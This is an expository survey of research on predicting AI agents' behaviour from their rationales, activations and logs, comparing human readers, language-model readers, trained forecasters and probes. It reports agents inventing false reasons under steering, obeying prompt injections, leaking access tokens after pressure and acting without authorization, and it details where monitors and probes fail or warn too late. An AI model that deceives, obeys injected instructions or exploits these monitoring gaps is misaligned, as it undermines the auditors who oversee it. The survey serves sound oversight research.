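Cox and colleagues, who could often predict a small model's answer from its activations before it began to reason, also tried a more direct intervention. They separately averaged the activations that preceded "yes" answers and those that preceded "no" answers, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction, w. While the model wrote its reasoning, they added a multiple of w to its activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) to push it toward the answer it had not given. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w.

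Pushing along w changed more answers than pushing in random directions. A strong random push changed up to about half of them, as one would expect if the model had started guessing. The gap was widest for the larger models, whose answers changed less under random pushes. But in a separate test on a model trained to reason at length, neither kind of push changed many answers.

When steering produced a wrong answer, the model often either made up a fact or stated only true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In one example of a made-up fact, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the soccer player Lionel Messi was plausible. It answered correctly without steering, but when the researchers steered it toward "yes," it wrote that Messi is a basketball player.

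An auditor can look for both problems in a log by checking whether the facts in each rationale are true and support the action, but this would probably miss most made-up reasons. Cox and colleagues steered models away from correct answers, and no sound argument from true facts can support a wrong answer. A model that settles early on a correct answer can easily find true facts to support it, so its reasoning may look perfect.

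The experiment also doesn't show exactly when the model invented the false statement about Messi. The researchers kept pushing while the model wrote, so they may have influenced the statement directly, rather than only the answer it supported.

### A secret choice that didn't exist

An agent may also describe a decision it never made. Shkolnikov (2026) demonstrated this with a guessing game in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The experiment gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told each model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE." After some yes-or-no questions about the choice, the model had to say which option it had chosen.

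It would be natural to take the answer as a report of the earlier choice, but it can't be one, for the following reasons:

1. A language model's state depends only on its fixed parameters and the text it has processed so far.
2. The text was identical in every run of the game until the model gave its final answer.
3. The model was therefore in the same state in every run, and could not have been holding option 3 in one run and option 7 in another.
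4. The final answers nevertheless varied across all ten options. The difference between runs arose only when the software randomly selected an answer from the probabilities the model gave.

Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or a later reason for it, as evidence that the choice or reason already existed. The mistake is possible even if a model gives the same answer every time, because that answer shows what the model favors after reading the question, which may differ from what it favored before.

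When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. If the prompt also supplied a reason, such as that 8 is an even number, their explanations repeated it. When the prompt supplied no choice, the explanations fitted whichever option had come up. Asking several times in separate copies of the same game could produce 3, then 7, then 1, which might look like a model changing its choice.

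These results are compatible with those of Cox and colleagues. If researchers can read an answer from a model's activations before the model reasons, the model already favors that answer given the question, so it would usually give the same answer if rerun. Shkolnikov's argument rules out a hidden choice that differs between runs with identical text.

The argument applies to an agent only if the auditor knows all the text the agent processed. Suppose a coding agent skips a slow test and, when asked why, writes, "I decided at the start to leave the slow tests until last." If the agent wrote that plan in hidden reasoning and the software kept it, the report could be accurate. If no earlier text mentions the plan, the explanation isn't good evidence that the agent had one. It may just be a sensible account of the logged steps that the auditor could also have written.

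### How an invented reason can start to predict

A report that reveals nothing about an earlier choice may still predict later ones very well. In another version of the game, Shkolnikov let the model pick an option at random and left that pick in the text. Because the model could read the pick, its later answers favored the same option in about 99% of cases. If all ten options had been equally likely, an auditor would have guessed the first answer correctly 10% of the time and later ones about 99%.

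A reason could do the same for new decisions. Suppose the refund agent wrote its $50 rule only after approving the first request, and had never used it. If it rereads the rule when the new customer asks for $45, it may well apply the rule for the first time. People seem to do something similar. Wu cites experiments in which people later preferred faces they had been tricked into thinking they had chosen, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted their voting intentions.

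Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, published game logs that contain a possible example of an explanation given after one choice that helps predict the next. Their models had to work out the rules of simple video games in which every object was identified only by a color name. After winning a level, DeepSeek V3.2 guessed in its reasoning that the goal was to pick up the orange object and take it to the green one. At the start of its next attempt, it planned to do that. The explanation could have helped an auditor forecast the model's next moves, but the auditor might have made the same forecast from the winning moves alone, so the example doesn't show that the written explanation made a difference.

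### The visible action may be enough

Agents can stay consistent with a past choice even when they have no written reason for it to reread. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. The model answered with a single letter and no explanation. A second prompt gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. The advice supported the first answer, opposed it or was blank. In half of the conditions, the researchers replaced the first answer with "xx" so the model couldn't see it.

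| Situation | Changed its answer when the first was hidden | Changed its answer when the first was visible |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Advice for the other option | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All kinds of advice, first answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Gemma was much more likely to stick with its answer when it could see it, a tendency known as choice-supportive bias. With blank advice, it never changed an answer it could see. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model, so Gemma wasn't just repeating whatever letter it saw. The researchers also checked this with a very easy task, finding the even number in a pair. Gemma changed its answer 74.5% of the time when they replaced its correct answer with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible.

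GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to stick to an answer when they could see it. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result suggests that auditors could wrongly credit a rationale for consistency that the action alone would have produced. A baseline that uses only behavior already captures any tendency to repeat past actions.

Despite this bias, Gemma changed its answer in 39.2% of cases when the answer was visible and the advice opposed it. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule implies, while supporting advice raised it by about the right amount. These results and the effect of pressure in Wu's experiment suggest that an auditor should rely less on both past choices and past reasons once a user has objected to them.

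### What happened when models lost their past reasoning

*Reason to Play* seems to show that models solve many more levels when they can reread their past reasoning. In one condition, the software copied the model's reasoning into the conversation after each move. In the other, the conversation contained only observations and actions. Without the reasoning, the share of levels solved fell from 65% to 18% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 55% to 19% for the largest Qwen 3.5 model.

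Botos and colleagues describe the drop as uniform across all eight models, but the weakest model must have done slightly better without its reasoning. They report that it solved 11% of levels with reasoning and that no model solved less than 13% without it.

The larger problem is that the second condition also turned off the models' reasoning mode. The models lost both their old notes and the ability to think before each move, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Mouseli and Moayedi's file-archiving experiment did separate them, and new reasoning accounted for nearly all of the benefit in the shorter task. Also, a model that keeps walking into the same wall is very predictable, so solving more levels doesn't necessarily make a model easier to predict.

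The logs also include cases where past actions predicted choices better than past reasons did. After winning a level, some Qwen models replayed the winning route exactly, even when their own reasoning had described a shorter one. An auditor who believed the reasoning would have wrongly forecast the shorter route. Larger Qwen models replayed routes less often, and the DeepSeek models hardly ever did. An auditor may therefore need to check whether each agent tends to follow its stated reasoning or repeat its past actions.

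### Delete, replace or keep the reason

Wu came closer to separating the action from the reason by adding a condition in which the models gave only the letter of the response they preferred, without an explanation. The false statement about their choice then contradicted a single letter instead of a paragraph. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 51.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% when it had given an explanation. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, and one model showed the opposite pattern. Six models almost always caught the false statement, whether or not they had an explanation to reread.

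A written reason may therefore make a few models more likely to stick with a past choice. The choices themselves may also have been weaker because the models made them without writing an explanation, and Wu found that weak preferences were easier to overturn. In a better test, the agent would choose and explain as usual, and researchers would edit the log only afterward.

An auditor who can rerun the agent could pick any step where it has just written a rationale, make several copies of the log, change only the rationale or the action it explains, and run the next step many times from each copy. This resembles the substitution tests on reasoning just before an action, except that the edited reasoning belongs to an earlier decision.

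Here are invented results for the refund agent. It has approved a $40 refund for a long-standing customer, and the next request is for $45 from a new customer.

| What the agent can read about the first request | Approves the second request |
|---|---|
| The approval and its original reason: "I approve anything under $50" | 90% |
| The approval only | 70% |
| The approval and a different reason: "This customer has been with us for years" | 35% |
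| Neither the approval nor a reason | 60% |

Seeing the approval raises the rate from 60% to 70%, which is the effect of the past action. Adding the original reason raises it to 90%. Replacing that reason with one that fits the first approval equally well but doesn't cover the new customer lowers the rate to 35%, so the content of the reason matters. If both reasons had produced 90%, the auditor would conclude that any justification makes the agent more willing to approve, and that reading the particular reason is of little use.

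We can't tell from these numbers why the agent approved the first request. It could have picked its reason at random. Suppose it writes each of the two reasons half the time, then decides later requests at the rates in the table. An auditor who never sees the reasons would do best to forecast approval every time, and would be right in 62.5% of cases. An auditor who reads them would forecast approval after the first reason and refusal after the second, and would be right in 77.5%. The predictive gain is 15 percentage points, for an NSG of 0.40, even though the reasons don't explain the choice they accompany.

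A few precautions would make the test more reliable:

- The replacement should be about as long as the original and shouldn't mention the next decision. Otherwise the agent may just be following an instruction.
- Deleting text also shortens the log, so the auditor should try neutral filler of the same length as well.
- The agent's reasoning settings have to stay the same in every copy, unlike in *Reason to Play*.
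- Some providers feed an agent's hidden reasoning back to it. Removing only the visible summary would leave the original in place.
- Some copies should attribute the approval and its reason to another agent. If the effect then disappears, as it did for Gemma's answers, the agent is trying to be consistent with itself and may ignore the same reason in a colleague's message.

Telling 70% from 90% with reasonable confidence takes about 60 runs of each copy, while telling 70% from 75% takes about 1,250, so the test is practical only for fairly large effects or steps that take little compute. The auditor should also repeat it at many steps and check whether the reason still matters five or ten steps later, because an agent may follow a rule it has just written but drop it once the log fills with other material. Similarly, people may adopt the attitude their reasons imply only for a while.

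## Choosing who or what reads the log

A rationale can improve a forecast only if the reader can use it. Auditors can read the log themselves, give it to a general language model, or train a model on the agent's past logs. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activations instead of its text.

| Reader | What it has to see | What it has to learn from |
|---|---|---|
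| Person | The text of the log | Nothing, or examples that take hours to study |
| General language model | The text of the log | Nothing, or some examples in the prompt |
| Model trained on past logs | The text of the log | Thousands of earlier runs with known outcomes, and ideally a copy of the agent's weights |
| Probe | The agent's activations, which requires its weights or the developer's help | As few as 50 to 100 labeled examples |

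An outside auditor of a commercial agent usually can't get its weights, and so can't use a probe. The provider may also hide the raw reasoning, which leaves the other readers with an incomplete log.

### People

Explanations did little to help people predict GPT-4's answers, and people also struggle to tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influence later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people the reasoning that two models had written for simple math problems and asked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. To find the right answer, the researchers had removed earlier sentences one at a time and had the model rewrite the later one. They counted a removed sentence as influential if the rewrite changed the later sentence's meaning. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared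 with 25% for guessing.

In one problem, a man runs 60-meter sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," not the one that gave the distance. The prompt also gave the distance, so the model could still find it there after the researchers removed the sentence that stated it. The test is therefore hard for people who look for the source of a fact, and it doesn't measure how well they forecast answers.

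In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) asked seven graduate students to read the reasoning that older open models had written in response to harmful requests and predict whether the final answer would be safe. The students were right 76% to 78% of the time. Always predicting "unsafe" might have done nearly as well, because up to 75% of the answers in the researchers' data were unsafe. Students who received 100 labeled examples did no better than those who didn't. One student estimated that studying the examples properly would take 20 hours.

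### General language models

A general model reads logs much faster than a person, but weaker models miss a lot. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had read a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in material such as an email. They reran each agent many times from the moment it read the injection, and from points partway through its reasoning, to estimate the best score any reader could reach at each point.

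When a Qwen3-8B agent acted without reasoning first, differences between situations accounted for 91% of the variation in whether it obeyed the attacker. With reasoning switched on, they accounted for 62%, so reruns of the same situation ended differently more often. A forecaster who knows only the situation is therefore wrong more often when the agent reasons before acting. In banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning resolved about 36% of the remaining uncertainty about the outcome, and the first 70% resolved 62%.

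GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model without reasoning fell significantly short of the best possible score in all 15 comparisons. They mostly recognized which situations were risky, but not which runs would go wrong. Stronger readers, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, fell significantly short in only 3 of 18 comparisons. But the researchers had told all these readers the attacker's instruction, which an auditor often wouldn't know.

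Jia and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need this information. They continued the agent's run several times from the current point and had a language model judge the simulated actions. With GPT-5 as the judge, the method never fell significantly short. However, each forecast requires several partial reruns of the agent.

### Training a reader on past runs

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained models they call Behavior Forecasters. A forecaster reads a single run of a reasoning model, consisting of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. It then predicts how the model would behave in related runs. The method has four steps:

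1. Choose a target. One target was the chance that the model would repeat its answer if it ran again on the same prompt. The other was its sensitivity to each part of the prompt, meaning how much less often it would give that answer without that part.
2. Produce labels by rerunning the model. The researchers ran each prompt ten times. If c of n usable runs gave a certain answer, the repeat label for each of those runs is (c − 1) / (n − 1). With eight "true" answers out of ten, each "true" run gets 7/9, or 0.78, and each "false" run gets 1/9, or 0.11. For sensitivity, they also ran the prompt ten times without each part. If removing a sentence cuts the answer's frequency from 90% to 30%, the label for that sentence is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9 = 0.67.
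3. Train a copy of the model. The forecaster starts with the reasoning model's own weights and a new output layer, and training adjusts all of them to match the labels. For sensitivity, the researchers put a second copy of the prompt after the answer, so that the forecaster could score each part of the prompt after processing the reasoning and answer.
4. Forecast. The trained copy processes a new run once and outputs a score, without writing any text.

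The researchers compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs without being trained on them. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means a reader put all the cases in the right order and 0 means its order was unrelated to the right one.

| Model and target | Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, repeating its answer | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
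| Qwen3.5-2B, sensitivity to the prompt | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
| OLMo-3-7B, repeating its answer | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| OLMo-3-7B, sensitivity to the prompt | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |

The forecasters' advantage at predicting repeated answers varied. For OLMo, it was largest on logic puzzles, where the forecaster scored 0.627 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.245. On fact-checking questions, Claude scored slightly higher than the forecaster (0.607 to 0.580). On math word problems, the forecaster scored only 0.140, and GPT-5.4 and Claude were near zero.

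### What the reasoning added

Levy and colleagues also trained OLMo forecasters on less information, which gives a comparison with and without reasoning, though for single questions rather than an agent's next step.

| What the forecaster read | Repeating the answer | Sensitivity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reasoning and answer | 0.568 | 0.723 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.316 | 0.714 |
| Prompt only | 0.348 | 0.567 |

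In the first two rows, the sensitivity forecasters also had the second copy of the prompt.

The researchers' claim that removing the reasoning "hurts both tasks substantially" is true for repeated answers, where the score fell by almost half. The sensitivity score fell by only 0.009, which could easily be chance, since they trained each version just once. The second copy of the prompt mattered far more for sensitivity. Without it, the forecaster scored only 0.578 even with the reasoning.

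The two targets may differ because a model's reasoning often contains signs of an unstable answer, such as repeated changes of direction, that can't be seen in the prompt. But the problem and the answer alone may be enough for a good reader to work out which facts the answer depends on. If agents are similar, their reasoning may show that a choice was close without adding much about which facts it depended on.

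### Predicting the exact next call

An auditor who wants to predict an agent's next action doesn't need to rerun the agent to get labels, because every past log already records what the agent did next. In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor this way to save time by running the agent's next tool call while the agent is still reasoning. The predicted call has to match the actual one exactly, including details such as search terms.

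| Predictor of a Qwen3-4B agent's next call | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.6% |
| The agent's own model | 29.1% |
| The agent's own model after training on examples | 44.1% |
| The agent's own model after further training with rewards | 61.2% |

The agent's own model was the largest of the three untrained predictors, so its advantage may not come from self-knowledge. The training also taught the model to do its tasks, so part of the later improvement could be because the agent had become easier to predict. The predictors read the agent's earlier reasoning together with its actions, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

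### Text compared with activations

Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a model computes its activations from its input. In principle, activations therefore add nothing for an ideal reader who has the agent's whole input, but like rationales, they can still help real readers.

In 2025, Chan and colleagues found that probes predicted safety much better than methods that read the text. For one small open model, a probe that predicted whether the final answer would be safe had an F1 score of 69. GPT-4.1-nano scored 52 from the text, and a text classifier trained on the task scored 44. The probe could also make predictions before the model had finished reasoning, with its F1 score rising steadily from about 50 at the start to between 75 and 80 at the end.

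The probe's advantage was less consistent for two models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The probe still had the highest F1, but an existing classifier for harmful text ranked the cases about as well for one model and better for the other. All the reasoning models and text readers in the study are now old. Jia and colleagues also found that probes predicted their agents' decisions no earlier than text classifiers did.

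Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, compared text and activations at several moments in the same agent runs. Four open models worked on tasks that came in two versions, which differed only in a single fact, such as a line in a policy, that determined whether an action was authorized. Three readers forecast whether the agent would act without authorization: a probe on the activations, a text classifier trained on word frequencies, and a general language model, not trained for this task, that read the agent's history and reasoning. The scores below are AUROC, another name for AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

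| Moment and comparison | Probe | Trained text classifier | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| After its reasoning, just before the action | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| Same moment, violations against the agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Same moment, violations against the same action when authorized | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

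Before the decisive fact appeared, the scores were between 0.48 and 0.51, and they couldn't have been much better because the two versions of each task were still the same. Just after the fact appeared, the probe was slightly ahead, but its score of 0.580 was too close to chance to be of much use. Text scored higher than the probe while the agent was writing its plan, and its lead was 0.05 two actions before the violation. All three readers were accurate once the agent had finished reasoning about the action.

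The last two rows suggest that the readers have different strengths. The probe was better at separating violations from the agent's routine actions, while the text readers were better at telling whether the same action was authorized, probably because the log stated the permission in words. The strong forecasts all came just before the action, so they could help a system block it but give an auditor very little notice.

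### Training may matter more than activations

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent asked another for a secret, such as an access token, for up to 20 rounds. The second agent often refused at first and later gave in. Before the model wrote any output, three readers had to identify the model call that would leak the secret. Raghav compared each leaking call only with calls from the same scenario and round.

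The probe had an AUROC of 0.98. A classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the same labeled calls, reached 0.96, while a commercial monitoring model without this training reached 0.75. Most of the probe's advantage over the monitoring model therefore came from training on the labeled calls, not from access to activations.

The word-frequency classifier read only the latest message the agent had received, so it used no rationale. The agent, a Qwen3-32B model, had its reasoning switched off. A trained reader's high score is therefore no evidence that an agent's reasons are informative.

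The probe's warnings also came late. In the episodes that Raghav used for development, it scored 0.96 for the leaking call but 0.75 one call earlier. It scored 0.53 at predicting whether an episode would ever end in a leak. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar limit for an agent moving through a grid. A probe predicted which of four possible moves came next 45.5% of the time before the agent reasoned and 50.6% afterward, but its accuracy dropped quickly for longer sequences of moves.

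### The cost of reading and of false alarms

Probes take by far the least computation to run. In the experiments by Fayyazi and colleagues, the general model processed about 4,000 tokens and took 33 seconds to check one action, while the probe took less than a tenth of a second. The general model also needed 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn.

Running a Behavior Forecaster also takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation estimated for the frontier readers. Most of the computation goes into producing the labels beforehand. The logic puzzles had about 145 removable statements each, so measuring sensitivity took about 1,450 extra runs per puzzle. Labels for repeated answers took only ten runs per prompt.

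False alarms can take up reviewers' time or interrupt harmless work, as well as using computation. Raghav set the probe's threshold so that it would flag 5% of calls in harmless episodes. It then caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, but only 24% of the calls it flagged were leaks. Because an episode contains many calls, 59% of the episodes in which the agent never gave in had at least one flag. That rate may be acceptable if a flag only sends one call to a reviewer, but not if it stops the agent. A stricter threshold would have stopped about one in 20 of the episodes in which the agent never gave in, but it caught only 26% of the leaking episodes.

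Gao found an even larger gap between ranking and detection. A probe that forecast whether an agent would follow an injected instruction had an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. Each case contained ten attempts, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the limit, so the threshold had to be very high.

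Even setting such a threshold takes data. Suppose an auditor uses the highest score among a set of safe cases. To be 95% sure that no more than 5% of new safe cases will exceed it, the auditor needs at least 59 independent safe cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Fifty-nine steps from one long log wouldn't be enough, because they aren't independent of each other.

### Moving to a new task

General models have an advantage on unfamiliar tasks because they don't depend on earlier examples. Levy and colleagues trained OLMo forecasters on two of their three datasets and tested them on the third, before and after a short round of further training. The table shows the rank correlations for repeated answers and the general readers' scores on the same datasets.

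| New dataset | Forecaster, no further training | Forecaster, after further training | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.537 | 0.607 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
| Math word problems | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.058 | −0.043 |

Without further training, the forecaster beat the general readers only on the math problems, where every score was low. Both general readers beat it on sensitivity to the prompt in all three datasets. Forecasters did better when the task changed less. One trained on other kinds of fact-checking scored 0.311 on claims about numbers, compared with 0.223 for GPT-5.4 and 0.173 for Claude.

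An auditor whose agent takes on a new job should therefore start with a strong general model and train a reader once there are enough logs from that job. Readers trained on actions may transfer better. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes one that predicts outcomes from agents' actions and the results they observed, and it also works on unseen tasks and models. It doesn't need the agent's internal activations, so an outside auditor could use a similar one.

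### Readable reasons and statistical signals

A trained model can use text to forecast even when a person would learn nothing from reading it. Levy and colleagues trained one OLMo forecaster from random starting weights, so it had never learned English. It scored 0.477 for repeated answers, compared with about 0.31 for GPT-5.4 and Claude. It may have used patterns such as the length of the reasoning or how often certain words appeared. Some of its score could also come from recognizing the type of problem, since a forecaster given only the prompt scored 0.348.

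People and general models can't easily find such signals by reading more carefully. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) reran a small model from each step of its reasoning to find the steps that changed its chance of reaching its final answer. One geometry solution contains two sentences that both look like ordinary self-checking. When the model wrote that it might have made "an error in the problem setup," that chance didn't change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

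Du and colleagues then trained models to find the important steps from the text. In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps that the better models ranked in the top 0.5% were important. In solutions with correct answers, only 8% to 16% were, which is still far above the roughly 2% expected by chance. Untrained models did much worse overall.

Translating a model's activations into text doesn't necessarily help either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested tools that do this. A probe could detect from the activations whether the model had used a hint, but reading the tools' text barely helped a language model detect it.

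An auditor can test a readable reason, such as the refund agent's $50 limit, and apply it to new requests. A trained reader might find instead that the agent usually refuses after writing an unusually long rationale. That pattern could predict refusals well, but the auditor couldn't use it to tell from a request alone whether the agent will refuse. It might also stop working after a developer asks for shorter rationales.

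Raghav's probe had a similar weakness. When Raghav replayed the leaking calls under a rule that allowed the agent to share the secret, the typical score didn't change. The probe detected upcoming disclosures but not whether they were forbidden, so an auditor would still have to read the rule.
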